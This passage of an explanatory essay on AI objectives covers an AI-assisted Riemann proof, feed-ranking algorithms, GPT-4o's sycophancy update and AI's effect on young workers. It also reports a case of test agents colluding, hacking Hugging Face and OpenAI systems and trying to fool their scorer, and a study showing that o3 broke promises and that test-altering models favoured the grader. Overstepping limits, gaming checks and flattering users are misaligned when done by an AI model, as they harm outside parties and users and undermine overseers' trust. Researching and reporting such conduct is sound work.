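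Mathematicians wanted new ideas as well as a correct proof. Williams quotes Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or an unknown connection between two fields. Four days after the announcement, Williams reported that the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas that would be useful elsewhere. Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. But passing the check is a much better proxy for whether a proof is correct than for whether it helps people understand the mathematics, since the checkers would have accepted a proof that nobody could learn from.

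### Why the proof doesn't settle the argument

The proof shows that an AI can reach a goal this difficult without seizing resources. Claude and Alpöge reached it in weeks, apparently with computers that Anthropic already had. Anyone who used Minsky's story to predict what an AI would do when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis was wrong.

But the story's defenders say that the machine would have a reason to take over the planet if it were strong enough and cared about nothing except the proof. They don't usually say that it would have to. Claude had an expert directing it, and nobody has suggested that it could have taken over the solar system. Nobody has tested what a far stronger agent would do if it were free to act as it liked. Mowshowitz heads one part of the post "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You", which seems right on this point. A system too weak to kill everyone will leave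 people alive whatever its goals are, so we can infer little about those goals from our survival.

Yudkowsky found the proof alarming. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This makes it harder for a sceptic to suggest that the problem just happened to suit AI, as one reasonably could about other famous problems AI had solved. Yudkowsky also expects the methods to work for anything that can be definitely tested, which he thinks includes making better AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing that it has "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium isn't deadly yet, but the same process might soon enrich it to that level.

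Mowshowitz notes that as recently as July, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected one in 2035. He allows that many of them don't keep their predictions up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Claude, asked for the chance that an effort like this would succeed within 40 days, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. People who feel safe because forecasters put some ability decades away therefore have less reason to than they thought, though none of this shows that AI is about to become dangerous.

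Williams raises the best doubt about Yudkowsky's reading, which is that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. An AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's claim partly allows for this, since it covers only what can be tested, and nobody can repeat a wedding or the takeover of a planet thousands of times to see what works. The disagreement is therefore mostly about AI research, where developers can measure whether a new method produces a better model, but each trial takes time and computing power. If AI becomes as good at AI research as it is at proofs, its weakness at tasks like planning a wedding may not last long.

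### The break-in at Hugging Face

Four months before the proof, OpenAI was testing other agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill, when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from the report, but they say they noted in it every removal that was important to their conclusions.

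The test began on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board. Over the next five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly took part. They also organised the work themselves. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that received work often passed parts of it on to others.

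Most of this activity began because OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. These agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the required answers without doing the tasks. However, they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers and would disqualify them. They therefore wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped that Hugging Face held useful clues. According to Wijk and colleagues, this seems to have been a stronger motive than stealing answers to the tasks.

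The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the shared effort and were generally inclined to help their "peers". They were trying to deceive the scorer, and in a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. These conclusions depend on taking the agents' reasoning more or less at face value. That is reasonable when hundreds of them wrote similar things, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal why it acts.

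The attack apparently gave the agents little that helped them fool the scorer. Activity on the board fell sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the agents had finished their runs, including every coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. Agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that continued after 13 July. The investigators did not assess how much damage the agents did or how well OpenAI responded. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would let investigators run the models involved, interview staff and, ideally, remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Without that kind of experiment, it is hard to know whether the agents learnt this behaviour from training by reward or from something else.

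The break-in resembles the paperclip story much more than the Riemann proof does. The agents had a narrow goal, and pursuing it led them to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. They also knew that people would object and went ahead anyway, which illustrates the usual reply to Pinker's complaint that a clever machine would understand what its makers meant. The break-in is also a small example of agents acquiring resources to reach another goal, although the resource was mainly information.

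A paperclip maximiser protects itself so that it can go on making paperclips, but some of these agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. At first sight, this looks more like loyalty to a group than maximising a score. Some of the volunteers had less to lose than it seems, though. Recruiting agents looked for others near the end of their budgets, or told potential volunteers that they were already disqualified and so would give up nothing by helping.

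Claude also faced a task it couldn't complete in August, but unlike these agents, it settled for a smaller result and reported it honestly. The two cases differ in too many ways for this to show that one company's models are better behaved. Sumner was sending encouragement and had no automatic pass mark to award, while OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test in which they had to pass a scorer, often with no honest way to do so. A model that behaves well in the first situation might behave badly in the second.

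### Whether today's models are maximisers

A year before these events, AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argued that language models are not maximisers, because they learn mainly by imitating what people write. A system that becomes intelligent by imitating people should also develop goals like theirs. Language models became good at reasoning while their apparent goals remained vaguely human, although the older arguments had led people to expect that better reasoning would bring more single-minded pursuit of goals. According to the essay, it is hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 repeatedly counting a user's paperclips until nothing else is left.

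It also questions whether an AI would want to make itself ever more powerful. A rational AI that built a stronger successor couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals, which is the same problem people face now.

The essay then gives a good reason not to rely on its own argument. Developers first train newer reasoning models to imitate text, then train them by reward. Similar reward-based training led AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, to strategies that no human would have taught it. AI Frontiers warns that this second stage could pull models away from the human goals they learned by imitation. Human-like goals don't guarantee safety either, since people fight wars over scarce resources and might compete with AI for them too.

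Watching a model is not enough to tell what training by reward has done to its aims, because a model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever earns a high score will behave identically as long as the scoring is right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by making models believe that what their developers wanted differed from what would earn a high score. They called the automated process that scores a model's answers the "grader".

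They first generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. One set might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. They trained a copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what the grader and the users liked, never how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotation marks. If f is the feature they were counting, and R is how often the code shows it, the gap in the grader's favour is

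R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(users want f, grader wants the opposite).

Suppose the model uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs when the grader is said to want them, and in 30% when the users are. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users' preference more often would have a negative gap. The researchers had to describe both preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, the model inferred that the others agreed. A model told only about the grader's preference might change its style because it infers that the users would like it too.

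Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against fictional EU laws on coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training in all three comparisons. The gap changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. This suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. The gap in the grader's favour rose clearly on some tasks, but the rise was small or uncertain on others.

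Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and it then became clear that the task could be completed only with that tool. One set of documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other had described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

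| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before seeing any of the documents. So the main effect of the documents was to make the model honest when it believed honesty would score well. Nobody should rely on this improvement, because it could disappear as soon as the model came to believe that the grader no longer rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

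The researchers also examined two models that had learnt to cheat by altering tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks and rewarded them for passing. In the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The fake documents had never mentioned altering tests, so at least the first model seems to have learnt something more general than how to alter them.

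More training may not remove the tendency. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward, and acts on that, gets the same score as a model that pursues the goals its developers intended, so training has nothing to correct. Training the model on examples of honesty could teach it only that graders currently reward honesty.

The o3 evidence is limited because it comes from one training run of one model family, most of the tasks were short, and the versions tested had not gone through the safety training that might have changed the result. Training a model on thousands of fake documents may also change more than its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked other explanations for the growing gap, such as later versions remembering the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. The method usually gave the right answer on models they had deliberately trained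 to please one particular party, though it did poorly on the one trained to please users.

Even if the results hold for newer models, siding with the grader does not make a model a maximiser. Most graders cap the score, so a model that wants a high score can stop once all the tests pass, unless it is worried about losing the score later. The experiment also doesn't establish whether a model wants the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. It does show that training by reward can produce models that care more about passing than about what their developers want. Such a model is most likely to cause trouble when it can't pass honestly, and ExploitGym's impossible tasks accidentally put agents in that position. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model of this kind might, in the extreme, try to seize control of the scoring process itself. Some of the agents in July were already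 looking for ways to tamper with their scoring, although they could gain only a pass on a test.

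## Social media ranking and flattering chatbots: wrong objectives already in wide use

The programs that select what people see on social media are much simpler than the agents in OpenAI's hacking test. They don't plan and can't tamper with their own scoring, but they have been optimising proxy objectives on a huge scale for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that Facebook had nearly three billion users, who spent most of their time there on a feed ordered by an algorithm.

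### How a feed ranks posts

When somebody opens Facebook or X, the app has many more posts available than the person will read. For each post, a model predicts how likely this person is to do various things, such as like it, share it or reply to it. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The score of post p for person u is

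S(u, p) = w₁P₁(u, p) + w₂P₂(u, p) + … + wₙPₙ(u, p),

where each P is the probability of one kind of engagement and each w is its weight. Twitter, as X was then called, used ten kinds in April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. One of them was lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The model learns the probabilities from what users have done before, but people at the company choose the weights.

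Facebook chose new ranking weights in December 2017, because users were commenting, liking and resharing less than they used to. The company wanted more of what it called "meaningful social interactions". Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, describes how staff settled the weights in little more than a month. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments to predict which kinds would lead people to post more. For the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, which had to contain about five or more different words, was worth 30.

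Suppose a friend writes two posts on the same day, one with photos of the town's reopened library and one attacking the mayor. The weights below are Facebook's, but the probabilities are invented.

| What you might do | Weight | Library post: chance | Library post: points | Mayor post: chance | Mayor post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like it | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| React with an emoji | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 6% | 0.30 |
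| Reshare it without text | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Write a significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Total | | | 0.75 | | 1.70 |

You are four times as likely to like the library post, but the attack on the mayor scores much higher because it is more likely to draw you into an argument. Facebook could also multiply the total by a number for how close the poster and the reader were. With a multiplier of 0.3 for a stranger, the attack would score 0.51, less than the library post. With a multiplier of 0.5 for someone in the same Facebook group, it would score 0.85 and still rank above the library post. The real feed also used many other factors, including which pages a person had liked.

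Much of the press coverage focused on the five points for the "angry" emoji. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all the new emojis had the same weight, and the Cato Institute noted that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The example suggests that they had a point. Even if every emoji on the mayor post were angry and Facebook gave angry emojis no points, the post would still score 1.40. Facebook would also have to cut the weight of a comment from 30 to about 8 before the library post came first.

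### What the new weights rewarded

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that the change was meant to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed the company to say that the most divisive material was spreading best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. It had 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while articles about animals and self-care got few readers. BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, having lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year. But in a memo that November, Facebook's researchers reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were negative, and that the same was true well beyond BuzzFeed.

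Political parties adapted too. According to Hagey and Horwitz, one Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new algorithm had led it to go from half negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative may want to blame Facebook. Still, they describe a harm that is easy to miss if one looks only at readers, because the ranking weights also changed what people wrote. Unlike a propaganda campaign, this didn't require anyone to plan it.

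A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. A ranking change didn't create those divisions, but it could still have made them worse.

Whether the objective was misaligned depends partly on whose wishes we compare it with. The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, both of which the company wanted. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse. The algorithm therefore served the company's commercial aim fairly well but its publicly announced aim rather badly.

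### What users get and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues measured this difference on Twitter in February 2023. For 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users about each tweet. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily differ), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Reading the algorithm's choices also left people feeling slightly worse about their opponents.

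The researchers then compared engagement with what people said they wanted to see. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they preferred the political tweets it had not selected to those it had, by 0.18 standard deviations. This is evidence of a gap between what users engage with and what they want. It also weakens the argument that the algorithm merely gives people the political content they ask for.

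Ranking posts by what people say they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by users' stated wishes, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the new order left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before. The new ranking had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

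In a later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used an AI model to identify those values in posts. They measured how well the posts matched each user's values on a scale from −1 to 1. The accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to conflict with their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

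Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People often reply to things they dislike, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post would then see more posts like it, and argue with those. This is plausible, but the researchers haven't tested it with an experiment, and their evidence on individual behaviour comes from only 149 people.

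### Whether the feed changes people's politics

A feed with more angry posts does not necessarily make people angrier about politics in general. The best-known test is *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023). During the 2020 US election, they worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give a sample of consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

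A second experiment from the same election reduced the posts that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. These large experiments, with their precise estimates, are evidence against the view that feed algorithms are a main cause of polarisation.

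Part of the explanation may be that the experiments changed only what individuals saw. A Facebook user with a chronological feed still reads posts by politicians and publishers who have learnt to write for the algorithm. As Milli and colleagues point out, such experiments can't detect effects that come from changes in what everybody posts. They would have missed any effect of the Polish party's new style, for example.

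Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. Those who switched it off did not change their political views, as in the Meta experiment. But people who switched it on became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president.

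This seems to be because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists. People go on seeing those accounts' posts in a chronological feed, so turning off the algorithm doesn't undo what it did. An experiment that only turns it off may therefore miss an effect the algorithm had earlier. However, people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

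Switching the algorithm on changed opinions on particular issues, mainly among Republicans and independents, but did not make people identify more strongly with a party or dislike the other party more. The pursuit of engagement may not have caused the shift, since Gauthier and colleagues warn that the results may depend on the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk. His preferences are less likely to be the whole explanation, however, because an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

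The clearest evidence that a feed can make people dislike the other party comes from *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that targeted hostile political posts specifically. The researchers recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign and installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

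After three days with feeds unchanged, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, so the true effects could plausibly range from almost nothing to about twice as large. In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported about five points less anger and the second about five points more, again on a 100-point scale, but this difference had gone by the final survey.

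Piccardi and colleagues calculate that two degrees is about as much as feelings between American parties have cooled in three years. That comparison makes a small change sound rather large, since they measured it the day after the experiment ended and nobody knows whether it lasted. Their experiment doesn't contradict the others, because it removed more than 90% of one type of post, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes the mixture of all posts. The evidence as a whole supports the modest claim that ranking for engagement promotes hostile posts and that heavy exposure to them makes people somewhat more hostile, at least briefly. It doesn't show that feed algorithms are the main reason Americans of different parties dislike each other.

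### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

A chatbot can learn to win approval much as a feed learns to win comments. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problems that followed. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

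OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with newer data and changes to how the model used memory, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested separately.

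An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose you show a chatbot a poor business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and the thumbs ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the thumbs ratings count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, even though the scores from each signal are the same as before. OpenAI has not published the real weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the fault.

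Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI did not go that far, but admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release specifically measured flattery, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

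The trial with users was especially unlikely to catch the problem because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, on which a model that has learnt to win approval will do well. The testers' vague impressions didn't depend on that feedback, so they proved more useful than the numbers.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced some of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for flattery before future releases, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when users' ratings looked good. OpenAI did not say in its account how many people made a bad decision because of the update. A few days of encouragement from a chatbot could matter a great deal to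 someone in a crisis, but most users presumably came to no lasting harm.

### How far the paperclip comparison goes

Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law, and they begin much as Bostrom's story does, with people giving a system the wrong objective. Neither system needed to be very intelligent or to wish anyone harm.

Neither system could follow the paperclip story any further, because neither could stop its developers from correcting it. Facebook's engineers could change the weights of the algorithm that ordered posts, and OpenAI could bring back the old version of GPT-4o after the new one told people that terrible ideas were brilliant. Both systems had a limited range of actions, like the AI in the small paperclip factory, although a feed with billions of readers can still do a lot of damage.

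At Facebook, managers rather than the algorithm protected the goal from change. In 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had travelled far beyond the original poster's friends and followers. Others found that false content spread less if the algorithm stopped favouring posts likely to pass through long chains of resharing. Facebook made this change for health and civic information in the spring of 2020, but Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it. After a meeting with him, the head of the team wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was Facebook's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions). Nearly a year and a half later, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

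The "angry" emoji has a similar history. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that in 2019 Facebook at the last moment dropped a proposal to reduce the weight of emojis. In 2020 it cut the "angry" emoji to 1.5 points, and that autumn it planned to cut it to zero. Metz describes a July 2020 document showing that staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

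OpenAI corrected its mistake in days, while Facebook took years to make partial corrections. One reason is that anyone could recognise flattery in a single conversation, but finding out what a feed was doing took surveys and experiments. OpenAI also had an earlier model to return to, and little to gain from keeping one that was embarrassing it. Facebook's managers feared that a better feed would reduce engagement, and advertising brought in nearly all of the company's $86 billion revenue in 2020. A more mildly flattering model that users liked and journalists didn't notice might have stayed in use for much longer than four days.

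Moving hostile posts down the feed may hurt business less than Facebook's managers feared. When Piccardi and colleagues tested this on X, they found no significant change in how often people visited the site, liked posts or reshared them. But their experiment was too small to rule out a slight fall, which could still be expensive for a company of Facebook's size.

Correcting the objective may not undo all the damage. People in Gauthier and colleagues' study who turned off X's algorithm kept following the accounts they had found through it. This harm is recoverable, since they could still unfollow those accounts.

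## Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Facebook's feed and the flattering version of ChatGPT did harm because they had the wrong objective. AI could also harm workers while doing exactly what employers want, because it may be cheaper than paying a person. If this is happening, it should show up early in entry-level office work, where beginners tend to get the routine tasks that language models do well.

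### How the same automation can cut or raise employment

Economists usually analyse automation by task rather than by job. An accountant enters figures, checks them and advises clients, and AI may take over one of these tasks without being able to do the others. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from DG Trésor, the French Treasury, describes two opposing effects. Displacement occurs when AI does tasks that people used to do, so the same output needs less labour. The productivity effect occurs when cheaper output leads customers to buy more, and employers need people for the remaining tasks. AI can also create new tasks, such as checking the AI's work.

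Suppose an accounting firm prepares 100 sets of accounts a month. Each takes four hours of data entry and six hours of checking and advice, so the firm needs 1,000 hours of labour. AI then takes over the data entry at negligible cost. If labour is the firm's only cost, wages stay the same, and competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 40%.

How many more accounts the firm then sells depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, sales are multiplied by 0.6⁻ᵋ. Each set of accounts needs 0.6 times as much labour as before, so the total number of hours is

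L = 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.6⁻ᵋ = 1,000 × 0.6¹⁻ᵋ.

| Elasticity of demand, ε | Sets of accounts sold | Hours per set | Total hours | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6 | 600 | −40% |
| 0.5 | 129 | 6 | 775 | −23% |
| 1 | 167 | 6 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 215 | 6 | 1,291 | +29% |

The technology is the same in every row, but employment falls when the elasticity, ε, is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. If the firm kept some of the saving as profit, the price would fall less, so there would be fewer extra customers. New tasks can also make up for lost ones. With ε at 0.5, a new service needing 225 hours of work a month would return employment to its original level.

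Total hours can rise even when beginners lose work. Suppose juniors did all the data entry and seniors did everything else. In the last row, seniors' hours rise from 600 to 1,291 and the juniors' 400 hours disappear. Total hours grow by 29%, but the firm stops taking on school-leavers and graduates unless it finds other work for them.

### The 19% gap in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a milder version of this pattern in records from ADP, an American payroll company. They followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings based on OpenAI's GPT-4 of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. The ratings describe what AI could do, which may differ from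 what employers use it for.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%.

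Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people left those jobs no more often than before. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs.

The researchers announced these results in August in a post titled *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers…* They ruled out widespread displacement because total employment at the firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and older workers had no comparable gap. Employment among all 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss in more exposed ones.

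The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from a second measure, based on Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic distinguishes between people handing a task over to Claude and people getting Claude's help with it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell most in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over. Employment growth in this age group was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use, and the association shrank steadily with age. Among workers over 40, employment growth was slightly higher in occupations where people more often used Claude for help.

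Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Someone with 20 years of experience also has knowledge learned on the job, such as which client always sends the wrong figures. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could measure the two kinds of knowledge only indirectly, and they stress that their results do not prove cause and effect.

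Pay has changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young people showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI, although the records cover only base pay, not bonuses or shares. Employers may be slow to change what they offer, or the effects of AI on pay may be cancelling each other out.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and other explanations

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and more expensive borrowing discourages firms from hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates reduced the difference only to 17.8 points. The adjustment is imperfect because it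 relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. Still, the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall, so interest rates are unlikely to be the main cause.

A correction after the pandemic explains more of the decline, but only the earlier part. In 2020, young people's employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018 and 2019 level, relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain and were more or less complete by November 2022, when a simple correction would have ended. The remaining 17 points came later. Overhiring of programmers by technology companies doesn't fully explain the decline either, since leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result.

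A general hiring freeze could produce a similar gap even if AI had no effect. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later. A freeze would therefore reduce the number of young accountants faster than the number of young waiters, because a 23-year-old accountant has almost certainly just started, while a 23-year-old waiter may have had the job since 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by looking at jobs that don't require a degree and at 18- to 21-year-olds, and found similar gaps in both.

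Education is harder to rule out. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference of 17.9 points fell to 9.1, and in a second sample of firms it fell to 5.9, which could be due to chance. The adjustment is appropriate if graduates are struggling because their schooling suffered during the pandemic, since that has nothing to do with AI. But if AI is replacing the knowledge that a degree provides, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

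Remote work is the other serious rival explanation, since beginners may be harder to train when they work from home. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, the economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. Once they accounted for remote work, the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to the payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. Until somebody finds out which data are misleading, remote work could account for some of the gap.

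### Evidence from other data and other countries

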